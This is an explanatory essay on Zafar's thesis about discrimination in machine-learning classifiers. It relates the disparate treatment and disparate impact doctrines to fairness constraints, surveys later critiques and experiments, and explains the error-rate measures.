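# Muhammad Bilal Zafar's doctoral thesis on discrimination in algorithmic decision making

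## What the thesis means by discrimination, and how it turns two legal doctrines into formulas

Muhammad Bilal Zafar's *Discrimination in Algorithmic Decision Making* is a doctoral thesis in computer science on how to keep automated decisions from discriminating against groups such as women or racial minorities. Zafar did the research at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and defended the thesis at Saarland University in Germany on 4 February 2019. It is about classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort people into two classes (hire or reject, lend or refuse). Lenders had used scoring formulas since the 1950s, and the parole system had used them since the 1970s. By the mid-2010s machine learning had spread the practice to many more decisions, and reports of bias had begun to appear. In a well-known 2016 report, the news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS,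 a tool US courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against African-American defendants.

The thesis joins three papers from 2017 that Zafar wrote with Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi. Adrian Weller also co-wrote the last. One paper gives a way to train classifiers while limiting two forms of discrimination known from law, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Another adds a measure based on errors, and the last adds two measures based on what each group would prefer. The thesis's subtitle, *From Principles to Measures and Mechanisms*, describes the order of work. Zafar starts from an idea of what makes a decision wrongful, writes it as something a computer can calculate, then builds that into the training. The middle step matters because a classifier can satisfy the formula and still discriminate if the formula doesn't match the principle.

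### Wrongful relative disadvantage

Zafar takes his general definition of discrimination from the philosopher Andrew Altman, who describes it as practices that "wrongfully impose a relative disadvantage" on people because they belong to a salient social group.

The disadvantage is relative to another group, and different treatment alone is not enough. Segregation in the American South, Altman's example, treated Black and white people differently and may have held everyone back, but only Black people were its victims. A group is salient when membership in it shapes social life across many settings, which is true of race and gender but not of eye colour. Legislatures turn this idea into lists of protected traits, which can change. EU law includes language, and US law added genetic information only in 2008. An employer who rejects applicants on a whim may be unfair but doesn't discriminate under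 this definition, because the rejections don't follow group lines. Zafar calls a protected trait a sensitive feature and writes it as z. To keep the formulas short, he gives it only two values, 0 and 1.

Altman's phrase does not settle which relative disadvantages are wrongful, and the five measures in the thesis amount to five answers. Under disparate treatment, a decision is wrongful if it depends on the trait itself. Under disparate impact, the wrong is that one group receives favourable decisions less often. Under disparate mistreatment, it is that the classifier makes errors more often for one group than for another. The remaining two measures do not require equality. Under preferred treatment, a group is wronged only if it would receive favourable decisions more often from another group's classifier. Under preferred impact, it is wronged only if it would receive them more often from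 a chosen classifier with equal acceptance rates.

### The two legal doctrines

Disparate treatment and disparate impact are terms of US law. The EU counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination.

Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, a decision maker can commit disparate treatment by openly considering a protected trait, however little weight it carries, or by relying on something else with the intent to discriminate. The standard example of the second form is redlining, in which US lenders refused credit to residents of certain neighbourhoods because of the neighbourhoods' racial makeup, whatever the merits of the individual applicant. Neighbourhood served as a proxy feature, a non-sensitive fact that carries information about a sensitive one. The law allows some open use of protected traits, such as a mandatory retirement age for airline pilots.

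Sometimes there is direct evidence of disparate treatment, such as a bar advertising that it won't serve a minority. Otherwise the plaintiff has to argue, roughly, that the same applicant with a different race or gender would have got the job. EU courts similarly look for a comparator, someone in a similar position outside the group. EU law does not require intent for direct discrimination. According to many US sources, disparate treatment does require intent, though according to others unconscious bias can also produce it. Zafar reports that it is unclear how US courts would handle a case of unconscious bias.

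Disparate impact concerns rules that look neutral, such as a hiring exam that every applicant takes. Proof under Title VII has three steps, which Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, set out from the statute and the case law:

1. The plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group.
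2. The employer may defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

EU courts accept a similar defence of necessity, and they decide case by case how large a gap has to be.

Two Supreme Court cases illustrate the middle step. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests, which excluded Black workers at a higher rate. The company lost because it had not shown that the requirements were related to the jobs. Zafar contrasts this with *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), about a promotion exam at the New Haven fire department, where the Court found no evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job and so saw no disparate impact liability. His summary omits that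 the plaintiffs were the mostly white firefighters who lost their chance of promotion when the city threw out the exam results. The city did so because white candidates had done much better and it feared a disparate impact suit. The firefighters sued for disparate *treatment* and won. The more awkward lesson for anyone designing a classifier is that an attempt to repair a disparity can itself be unlawful if it takes race into account without strong grounds.

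Zafar relies on the legal scholar Reva Siegel to explain why there is a doctrine that doesn't require intent. Once a society bans discrimination, people who still want to discriminate hide it, and a test of outcomes can expose them. Others are biased without knowing it. An unbiased employer may also select for traits whose distribution reflects past discrimination, which continues that discrimination even though nobody designed the rule to do harm.

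### From doctrine to formula

A classifier is trained on past cases. Each case describes a person by a list of features x, such as income and payment history, and a label y, which is +1 for the favourable class (repaid the loan, say) and −1 for the other. Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise a loss, which is a penalty for getting the past cases wrong. These parameters define a decision boundary, the surface that separates the people the classifier accepts from those it rejects. Each person's score is their signed distance from the boundary, d(x), which is positive on the accepting side and negative on the other. The classifier's decision, ŷ, is +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 otherwise.

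Suppose a lender's score is income in tens of thousands of dollars, minus twice the number of missed payments, minus 3. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has missed no payments scores 5 − 0 − 3 = 2 and gets the loan. A second applicant with the same income but two missed payments scores 5 − 4 − 3 = −2 and is refused. Logistic regression, one of the classifiers Zafar uses, also turns the score into a probability that the label is positive, 1/(1 + e^(−d(x))). This probability is 0.88 for the first applicant, 0.12 for the second, and exactly 0.5 for anyone on the boundary.

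Zafar restricts the thesis to classifiers whose loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped as a function of θ), so that a computer can find the lowest point quickly even with a lot of data. Support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, also have a convex loss.

In this setting a classifier is free of disparate treatment if

ŷ(x, 0) = ŷ(x, 1) for every person in the data.

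If only a person's sensitive feature, z, changes, the decision must stay the same. This condition is close to the argument that a plaintiff without direct evidence has to make. A group-blind classifier, which does not receive z when it decides, satisfies it automatically.

A classifier is free of disparate impact if

P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1).

The probability of acceptance must be the same in both groups, regardless of individuals' features. A classifier that doesn't use group membership can easily fail this condition, since income or neighbourhood may differ between the groups.

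Exact equality is a limiting case. Zafar imagines an administrator who looks at a range of classifiers, with a gap between acceptance rates of 0.5, then 0.4, and so on down to zero. US practice has more often used a ratio. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies issued for employee selection, treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the other group's as evidence of adverse impact. At exact equality the gap is zero and the ratio is one, so the two measures agree. Short of that they can diverge badly:

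| Acceptance rates of the two groups | Difference | Ratio of acceptance rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.02 and 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.2 to 1 |

In both rows, 18 more people in every hundred get the favourable decision in one group than in the other. By the four-fifths ratio, the top row passes and the bottom row fails by a wide margin. But the ratio depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. In the top row, the disadvantaged group is ten times as likely to be turned away, which could matter a great deal in decisions about bail or basic banking. The difference between the two groups' rates is the same size either way, but it can make a tenfold gap in a scarce benefit look modest.

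### Where the formulas and the law part ways

The disparate treatment formula is narrower than the doctrine. A lender who wants to exclude Black applicants can delete race from the data, keep the neighbourhood, and satisfy the formula, because switching z changes nothing when the classifier never receives it. Yet this is redlining, which the law treats as disparate treatment. Zafar acknowledges the gap and explains that most features correlate with the sensitive feature to some degree, so correlation can't show whether the decision maker meant to discriminate. He suggests that the disparate impact formula is better suited to such cases. It can detect effective redlining, which lowers the excluded group's acceptance rate, but it doesn't distinguish a redliner from a lender with a sound business reason.

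A smaller mismatch is that the law counts any explicit use of the trait, however slight, while the formula counts only use that changes someone's decision. A classifier can therefore satisfy the formula while using gender, if the weight it gives gender is too small to change the decision for anyone in the data.

Economists have run much the same test on human decision makers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers pairs of invented résumés that were identical except for the name, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* classes this as a test of blindness, meaning whether the decision maker uses the trait directly. Even the neighbourhood was the same within each pair, so the experiment probably understates how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks. The chapter also questions what it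 means for two people to be identical except for race, if accent or dress is part of how people understand race. Switching z is easy in a dataset, where it is a column, but it is less clear whether the result describes any real person.

The disparate impact formula has the opposite fault. It catches too much because it covers only the first step of the doctrine. It flags both *Griggs* and *Ricci*, since in both cases the groups passed at different rates. The cases differed in whether the requirement was related to the job, and the formula has no term for that. Zafar writes that a disparity does not by itself create liability, and he later adds a version of the training with a business necessity limit, but he still names the formula after the whole doctrine.

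Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to this use of the name. They criticize a ratio version of the formula, with a cutoff of 0.8, that an earlier group of computer scientists introduced and fairness toolkits then adopted. They trace the cutoff to California in 1972, where, by one participant's account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. More importantly, the metric omits questions that a court has to settle. A court has to choose a comparison population, and the choice can decide the case. For example, the firefighters who serve Brooklyn could be compared with the people of Brooklyn or with those of all New York City. With a classifier, the comparison population is by default whoever is in the training data. The plaintiff also has to show that the practice caused the gap, and the defendant may justify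 the practice.

The four-fifths ratio also doesn't account for chance. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. Both fail the four-fifths test, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the test would have found adverse impact against men. Even at the larger firm, by a chi-squared test, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Courts therefore tend to prefer tests of statistical significance, and an employer may win with a ratio below four-fifths or lose with one above it. Chance matters less in the large datasets common in machine learning.

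Raghavan and Kim's other worry applies more directly to the thesis. Courts use such statistics after the fact, to decide whether a practice deserves a closer look. A developer who trains a classifier to satisfy the same statistic turns that statistic into a target. They argue that this invites gaming and discards information available during development, such as how well the model performs for each group.

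Nachbar (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, goes further and argues that discrimination law sets side constraints on how people may decide, rather than supplying a fairness function to optimise, and that unequal outcomes alone seldom matter legally. Zafar's constraints are mathematical, and one that equalises acceptance rates limits outcomes, whereas Nachbar's legal constraints limit the reasons for a decision. Nachbar is right that the law does not demand equal rates, but I think he overstates the point for employment, since under Title VII an unequal outcome obliges the employer to give a reason.

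US federal agencies have since withdrawn from much of their disparate impact enforcement. An executive order of April 2025 directed all of them to deprioritise it and directed the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant rules under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The Transportation Department rescinded its rule in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing the doctrine in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate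 impact* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the health department's final rule. For employment, the Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, so the justification that the formula leaves out matters even more. The opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths ratio, but it lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Title VII is unchanged, and private and state-law claims survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). These US measures don't affect the EU's separate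 law on indirect discrimination.

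## Avoiding disparate impact without using the sensitive feature to decide

A classifier that doesn't use the sensitive feature can still accept one group far more often than the other. Zafar's method narrows that gap by using the sensitive feature during training, but the finished classifier makes decisions without it. Zafar, Valera and colleagues first published the method in *Fairness Constraints* (2017).

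### Why acceptance rates are hard to constrain

The direct approach, minimising the loss on condition that the two acceptance rates differ by no more than some small amount, is difficult because an acceptance rate counts the people on one side of the decision boundary. If the lender in the earlier example subtracted 2.01 points for each missed payment instead of 2, everyone who had missed a payment would score slightly lower, but no decision would change, and neither would the rates, unless someone was almost exactly on the boundary. A rate changes only when someone crosses the boundary, and then it jumps. Training algorithms generally follow the slope of whatever they are optimising, and the slope of an acceptance rate is zero nearly everywhere.

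The condition is also non-convex, meaning that the average of two classifiers that satisfy it may violate it. An algorithm that searches such a space can stop at a solution far from the best one.

### Decision boundary covariance

Zafar therefore constrains a surrogate. If a classifier accepts one group much more often, that group's members probably also have higher scores on average, so he limits the link between group and score instead of the link between group and decision. His measure is the covariance between z and the signed distance d(x). Writing z̄ and d̄ for the averages,

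Cov(z, d(x)) = E[(z − z̄)(d(x) − d̄)] = E[(z − z̄)d(x)] − d̄ · E[z − z̄].

The last term is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. Over N training cases the estimate is

(1/N) Σ (z − z̄) d(x).

This has a simpler reading. Let N1 and N0 be the sizes of the two groups, so that z̄ = N1/N. Each member of group 1 then enters the sum with weight N0/N, and each member of group 0 with weight −N1/N. Collecting the terms gives

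(N0·N1/N²) × (mean distance in group 1 − mean distance in group 0).

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state as a theorem that the covariance equals the gap between the groups' average scores times a constant that depends only on group sizes. The constant is about 0.22 for gender in one of the thesis's datasets and 0.046 for age in the other, so the same limit on covariance allows a gap in average scores almost five times as wide in the second dataset.

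For a linear classifier, a group's average score is the weights applied to the group's average features. The covariance is then a linear function of θ, so limiting it keeps the training problem convex. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the same constraint in a different way and notes that the threshold, the constant term in the score, drops out of it. If the lender subtracts 4 instead of 3, everyone's score falls by one and the difference between the groups' averages stays the same, but the acceptance rates may change a great deal.

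### The two training problems

The first problem looks for the most accurate classifier within a limit c on the covariance:

minimise L(θ) subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z − z̄) d(x) ≤ c.

Lowering c towards zero should shrink the acceptance gap and raise the loss. Because the problem is convex, each solution is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other classifier of the same kind has both lower loss and lower covariance. This guarantee doesn't extend to what loss and covariance stand in for, accuracy and the acceptance gap, which are what a decision maker would care about. For several sensitive features, or one with several values such as race, Zafar adds a separate constraint for each feature or value. Separate constraints on gender and race don't limit what happens to Black women in particular.

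The second problem swaps the goal and the limit:

minimise |(1/N) Σ (z − z̄) d(x)| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*).

Here θ* is the classifier that ordinary training would produce, and γ is the extra loss the decision maker will tolerate, so γ = 0.1 allows a loss 10% above the minimum. Zafar writes that γ = 0 gives the greatest nondiscrimination possible with no loss of accuracy. For logistic regression, however, γ = 0 usually leaves the classifier unchanged, because the loss normally has a single minimum and only the original classifier meets the limit. Another version limits each person's loss separately, which can stop the new classifier from rejecting particular people whom the original accepted.

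Zafar presents the second problem as a version of business necessity, in which an employer may keep only as much disparity as its needs require. Later work on the legal search for less discriminatory alternatives has the same structure. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) set a minimum accuracy and look for the model that meets it with the smallest gap in selection rates. Because modern training involves randomness, running the same procedure twice can give two models with similar accuracy but quite different disparities, so a firm can train many and keep the least discriminatory. They give a rule for when to stop, based on an upper bound on the likely gain from training one more model. On credit and housing data, the gain per extra model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models. *Audits Under Resource,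 Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) addresses the position of a plaintiff who has limited resources and little information about the model, and has to work out whether a better one exists.

Because the problem is convex, retraining at the same γ would produce nothing new. But the method minimizes covariance rather than the gap in acceptance rates, so a plaintiff could still produce a classifier with a smaller gap at the same loss. The law doesn't supply a value for γ either. As Hays and colleagues recount, the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs" for an alternative, then said in 2023 that some added cost would not by itself defeat one. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely quantitative definition is enough and that the test needs a standard of reasonableness. A percentage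 of logistic loss is a poor unit for judging what is reasonable. In Zafar's plots, γ reaches 10 for one dataset and 100 for the other, which allows 11 and 101 times the optimal loss, and few employers could say whether their business needs that.

### The experiments

Zafar's experiments mostly come from the 2017 paper. The first simulated 4,000 people with two features each and gave half of the people positive labels. He chose how strongly group membership correlated with the label and trained logistic regression with successively tighter limits on covariance.

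| Correlation of group and label | Limit on covariance | Accuracy | Accepted, z = 0 | Accepted, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | None | 0.87 | 33% | 74% |
| Weaker | Loose | 0.82 | 44% | 62% |
| Weaker | Tight | 0.74 | 50% | 51% |
| Stronger | None | 0.87 | 21% | 87% |
| Stronger | Loose | 0.71 | 38% | 62% |
| Stronger | Tight | 0.60 | 47% | 46% |

The method works here, but it loses more accuracy as the correlation rises. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the groups' base rates (the share of each group whose true label is positive) differ. Even a perfect predictor would then accept the groups at different rates, so equalising the rates means making mistakes on purpose. Whether they are really mistakes depends on whether one trusts the labels. When Zafar also barred the classifier from rejecting anyone in the favoured group whom it had previously accepted, it accepted 98% of one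 group and everyone in the other under the stronger correlation, with an accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss.

The first real dataset, Adult, covers 45,222 people from US census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.846 and put 8% of women and 26% of men in the high-income class. In the data, 11% of the women and 31% of the men earn that much. The second dataset, Bank, covers 41,188 clients of a bank, and the task is to predict who will take out a term deposit. The sensitive feature is whether a client is between 25 and 60. The ordinary classifier had an accuracy of 0.911 and predicted that 6% of clients in that age range and 25% of the rest would take out a deposit.

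These accuracies should be compared with that of a classifier that rejects everybody. It would be right 75% of the time on Adult, where only a quarter of the people are high earners, and 89% of the time on Bank. It would also have equal acceptance rates across groups, because it accepts nobody. On Bank, adding constraints can lower accuracy by only about two points before it reaches this baseline, so a small loss is weak evidence that the constraints do little harm to the classifier's predictions.

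Zafar compared his method with three others. The worst moved or duplicated training cases before ordinary training and left large gaps between groups. The second penalises dependence between group and decision. It did about as well as his, but needs the sensitive feature when it decides. The third had the best trade-off. It trains an ordinary classifier, then sets a separate cutoff score for each group so that the acceptance rates match, which also requires knowing each person's group.

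To compare the methods on equal terms, he let his own classifier use gender too. On Adult it reached an accuracy of 0.839 with a gap of 0.09, while the thresholds reached 0.828 with a gap of 0.01. Because the gaps differed, he loosened the thresholds, which then reached 0.840 with a gap of 0.07, slightly better than his classifier on both measures. On Bank the two methods nearly tied, with accuracies of 0.908 and 0.909 and gaps of 0.01 and zero.

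The constrained classifiers also closed the gap differently on the two datasets. On Adult, they accepted more women and fewer men. On Bank, they only rejected younger and older clients whom the ordinary classifier had accepted, and accepted no more people from the other group. Zafar points out that a bank looking for customers would not want this, and offers the person-by-person limits as a remedy. With these limits, the classifier accepted more people from both groups but was less accurate for the same gap.

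### How well the surrogate tracks the gap

Zafar reports that smaller covariance went with a smaller acceptance gap on both real datasets. He calls this an empirical observation and gives an example where it fails. Six women and ten men have one feature each, with the boundary at zero. Five women score −1 and one scores 5, so the women's average is zero. The men's average is also zero, with half of them on each side of the boundary. The covariance is therefore zero, but the classifier accepts 50% of the men and 17% of the women.

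The covariance can also be far from zero when acceptance rates are equal. If two people in one group score −1 and +1, and two in the other score −1 and +3, both groups have an acceptance rate of one half, but their average scores are 0 and 1, and the covariance is 0.25. Both the thesis and the 2017 paper state that equal acceptance rates imply a covariance near zero in a large enough training set. This is wrong, because a million copies of these four people would have the same covariance. The claim would hold if the groups also had the same average score. A strict limit on the covariance can therefore exclude classifiers that already treat the groups equally by the thesis's own measure, even if they are more accurate than the ones it allows.

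Zafar suggests removing outliers before training, but Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, give a reason to doubt that this is enough. A flexible classifier can bend its boundary around a few people and give them extreme scores, which satisfies the constraint on the average while leaving most decisions unchanged. Training can therefore create new outliers after the original ones are removed. In their tests on the Adult dataset, tightening the constraint had almost no effect on the acceptance gap unless they also kept the classifier simple.

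They then compared methods on six datasets, with the covariance limit in Zafar's method set to zero. His method did reasonably well on Adult and on a Dutch dataset with a linear classifier, but left large gaps on both with a radial basis function kernel, which allows curved boundaries. On a set of celebrity photographs it did badly with both classifiers. Zafar had reported that the choice of kernel made little difference on Adult, so the outcome probably depends on how strongly each experimenter penalised complexity. One of his own simulations shows a mild form of the problem. With a curved boundary and the covariance limit at zero, acceptance rates went from 11% and 85% to 45% and 37%, overshooting equality by eight points.

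Lohaus and colleagues propose adding a fairness penalty during training, measuring the actual gap in acceptance rates, and using binary search to find a penalty weight that brings the gap close to zero. Khatti and colleagues instead replace the surrogate. They pass each score through a smooth curve from 0 to 1, so that an extreme score counts no more than a comfortably positive one. If every person's value on that curve is close to 0 or 1, a small gap between the groups' averages guarantees a small gap in their acceptance rates. Raw scores have no upper limit, so a small covariance offers no comparable guarantee. Their version gives up convexity, the property for which Zafar chose covariance, but Khatti and colleagues find that it is still practical to solve.

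Errors in the training data can also cause fair classification methods to miss their fairness targets. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) compared 13 approaches in *Through the Data Management Lens* and found that this often happened with those that alter the data or the training. Methods that adjust decisions afterwards, as thresholds do, were less affected.

### The dispute over group-blind training

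In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) object to using the sensitive feature z in training and hiding it afterwards. An exact surrogate would not answer this objection. If the other features completely reveal a person's group, a flexible enough classifier can reconstruct z and make the same decisions as a classifier with direct access to it. It passes the test for disparate treatment only because z is not one of its inputs.

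More often, the features only partly reveal group membership, and the classifier's decisions then depend on an imprecise proxy for it. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, with past hiring based only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers used Zafar's published code to train a classifier that hired men and women at nearly equal rates by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years' experience lost their offers because their hair was short, while some less experienced men with long hair gained offers.

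This happens because zero covariance requires the groups' average scores to match, and the classifier had only two features to work with. Men averaged six more years of experience, and women averaged nearly ten more units of hair length, so ten units of hair length had to count for about as much as six years of experience. The only other way to satisfy the constraint was to ignore both features. In general, the constraint gives weight to a feature because its average differs between the groups, whether or not it helps to predict the label.

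Lipton and colleagues found a milder version in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate past bias. The constrained classifier newly rejected 43 students in the test half, five of them women. It raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 71.4% to at most 77.6%. Thresholds raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

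They also prove that a group-blind classifier can never be more accurate than group-specific thresholds at the same acceptance rates. Accepting someone whose true label is positive with probability p is right with probability p, and rejecting that person is right with probability 1 − p. If the share of each group to be accepted is fixed, expected accuracy is highest when the members of each group with the highest p are accepted. This means using one cutoff per group, so a group-blind classifier can at best accept the same people.

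Zafar replies that the proof assumes an ideal predictor that knows each person's true probability, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge. No one has such a predictor with finite data, and he cites work by Woodworth and colleagues showing that adjusting thresholds after training can then be suboptimal. But finite data hampers group-blind training too, and the near-ties on Adult and Bank don't show whether it can match adjusted thresholds, because Zafar's classifier used the sensitive feature in those runs. Group-blind training may lose considerable accuracy. In the 2020 tests by Lohaus and colleagues, the group-blind methods that achieved near-perfect equality on Adult came close to a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, while Zafar's thresholds kept an accuracy of 0.828. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

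His other reply is that a lender may not know an applicant's race, and may not be allowed to act on it. The legal point is strong for US employment tests, because a 1991 amendment to Title VII bars different cutoff scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even as affirmative action. Zafar also relies on the policy scholar Mark MacCarthy, who reads recent Supreme Court decisions as more tolerant of adjustments that never refer to group membership, even when the features correlate with it. He leaves open whether courts would object to using the sensitive feature only in training.

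In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on photographs of faces to equalise acceptance rates, then tested how easily a simple classifier could read the protected trait from the network's internal state. In 71 of 72 pairings of task and trait, stronger enforcement was correlated with easier recovery of the trait, which reached 98% accuracy for gender in one case. They could also closely imitate a constrained network's decisions by adding a bonus for predicted gender to an ordinary score. In their view this is disparate treatment and probably unlawful in many US settings, though EU law leaves more room for such corrections. Faces are close to a worst case, since they show gender plainly. In the admissions data, a model predicting gender from the other features scored only 0.59, where chance is 0.5. The more the features reveal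 about the protected trait, the greater the risk that a model fully reconstructs it, and the weaker the legal advantage of group-blind training.

Neither reply removes the harm to individuals. Even if thresholds are illegal, the experienced woman with short hair has still lost a job for a reason unrelated to the work, because of a policy meant to help women. Zafar's person-by-person limits could protect her, although in his experiments he used them to protect members of the favoured group. The limits also apply only to people in the training data, so they would not protect a short-haired woman who applies the following year.

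## Disparate mistreatment: when error rates differ between groups

Equal acceptance rates are a sensible goal when nobody can tell whether past decisions were right. For example, a firm can't use hiring records that reflect its managers' prejudices to judge whether a new decision is a mistake. But when true outcomes are known, Zafar argues, equal acceptance rates can penalise qualified people. If groups repay loans at different rates, a lender can equalise acceptance rates only by refusing some people who would repay or accepting some who wouldn't. He reads *Ricci*, where the promotion exam was relevant to the job, as suggesting that a gap in acceptance rates is not wrongful in such cases.

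His alternative, disparate mistreatment, compares how often a classifier is wrong about each group. Mistakes can harm anyone, but they create a relative disadvantage, in Altman's terms, only when they affect one group more often. A perfect classifier passes this test however much the groups differ.

### Five error rates

"How often is it wrong?" has five possible readings, because errors can be counted as a share of different sets of people:

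| Error rate | Share of errors among | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Overall misclassification rate | everyone | none |
| False positive rate | people whose true label is negative | y = −1 |
| False negative rate | people whose true label is positive | y = 1 |
| False discovery rate | people the classifier labels positive | ŷ = 1 |
| False omission rate | people the classifier labels negative | ŷ = −1 |

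For each rate, a classifier is free of disparate mistreatment if the two groups have the same value. For false positives, that means

P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0, y = −1) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1, y = −1).

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed nearly the same measures at about the same time. Their "equal opportunity" requires equal false negative rates, and their "equalized odds" requires equal false positive rates as well.

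The right error rate to compare depends on whom the errors harm. When a judge decides whom to detain before trial, the positive label usually means "will reoffend", so a false positive means jailing someone who would not have reoffended. In lending, the positive label means "will repay", and the false negative rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) suggest using the false discovery rate when acting on a positive prediction is expensive, as with medical treatment, in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, the paper that introduced disparate mistreatment.

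### Six pedestrians

Zafar distinguishes the three measures with an invented example in which three classifiers decide whether police should stop each of six pedestrians on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon.

| Pedestrian | Bulge in clothing | Near a crime scene | Has a weapon | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | let go |
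| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | let go | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | let go | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | let go | stop | let go |

These decisions give the following rates, with men first in each pair:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share stopped | 1 and 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
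| False negative rate | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

C1 treats men and women with the same features alike, so it has no disparate treatment. But it stops men more often, which is disparate impact, and it misses armed women more often than armed men, which is disparate mistreatment. C2 stops men and women equally often, but it has disparate treatment because it stops Man 1 and not Woman 1, who has identical features. It also has disparate mistreatment, because its false positive and false negative rates both differ between men and women. C3 has disparate treatment because it stops Woman 2 and not Man 2, who has identical features, but its error rates are the same for men and women.

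When Zafar explains why unequal errors are wrongful, he gives classifier C1's false positive rates as 0 for men and 1 for women, but those figures belong to C2. C1 stops the only unarmed man and the only unarmed woman, so its false positive rate is 1 for both.

The example also shows, though Zafar doesn't point this out, that a classifier's error rates can be equal across groups and still be high. C3, the only classifier free of disparate mistreatment, is wrong about four of the six people, while C1 is wrong about three and C2 about two.

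### Training on the mistakes

Error rates are as hard to constrain directly as acceptance rates, for the same reason: they change only when someone crosses the decision boundary. Zafar again uses a covariance with the sensitive feature, but replaces the signed distance d(x) with

g(y, x) = min(0, y·d(x)).

When the label and the score agree in sign, y·d(x) is positive and g is zero. When they disagree, g is minus the person's distance from the boundary. The lender's second applicant in the earlier example scored −2. If that applicant would have repaid, g is −2, and if not, g is 0. The constraint keeps the covariance between z and g within a limit c:

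−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z − z̄) g(y, x) ≤ c.

This version limits the gap in overall misclassification. For false positives, the sum includes only people whose true label is negative, and for false negatives, only those whose true label is positive. Training can apply both constraints at once, and the finished classifier does not need z as an input.

g is zero for people the classifier gets right, so one person far out on the correct side can no longer cancel out the others, as the outlier did in the acceptance-rate example. But g still measures the size of each mistake, so ten small mistakes count the same as one mistake ten times as large. Two groups can therefore have the same average g but different error rates.

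The constraint makes the optimization problem non-convex. As a function of the classifier's parameters, g is flat at zero and then slopes downwards, which makes it concave. (The thesis calls it convex, but the error is harmless.) The constraint adds up g for one group and subtracts it for the other, so one part always curves the wrong way for a convex problem. A difference of two concave functions is also a difference of two convex ones, which convex-concave programming can handle. The solver replaces the wrongly curved part with a linear approximation at the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. The result can depend on the starting point and is not guaranteed to be the best classifier, so Zafar recommends trying several random starting points.

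Zafar has no comparable method for false discovery and false omission rates. Their denominators depend on whom the classifier labels positive or negative, so the set of people counted changes as training moves the decision boundary.

### A correction to the 2017 paper

The thesis repairs a flaw in the original constraints on false positives and false negatives. Zafar and colleagues had set g to zero for people with the irrelevant label but still averaged over everyone. With that formula, zero covariance means that, for false positives,

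The share of group 0 with a negative label, multiplied by the mean of g among those members, equals the same product for group 1.

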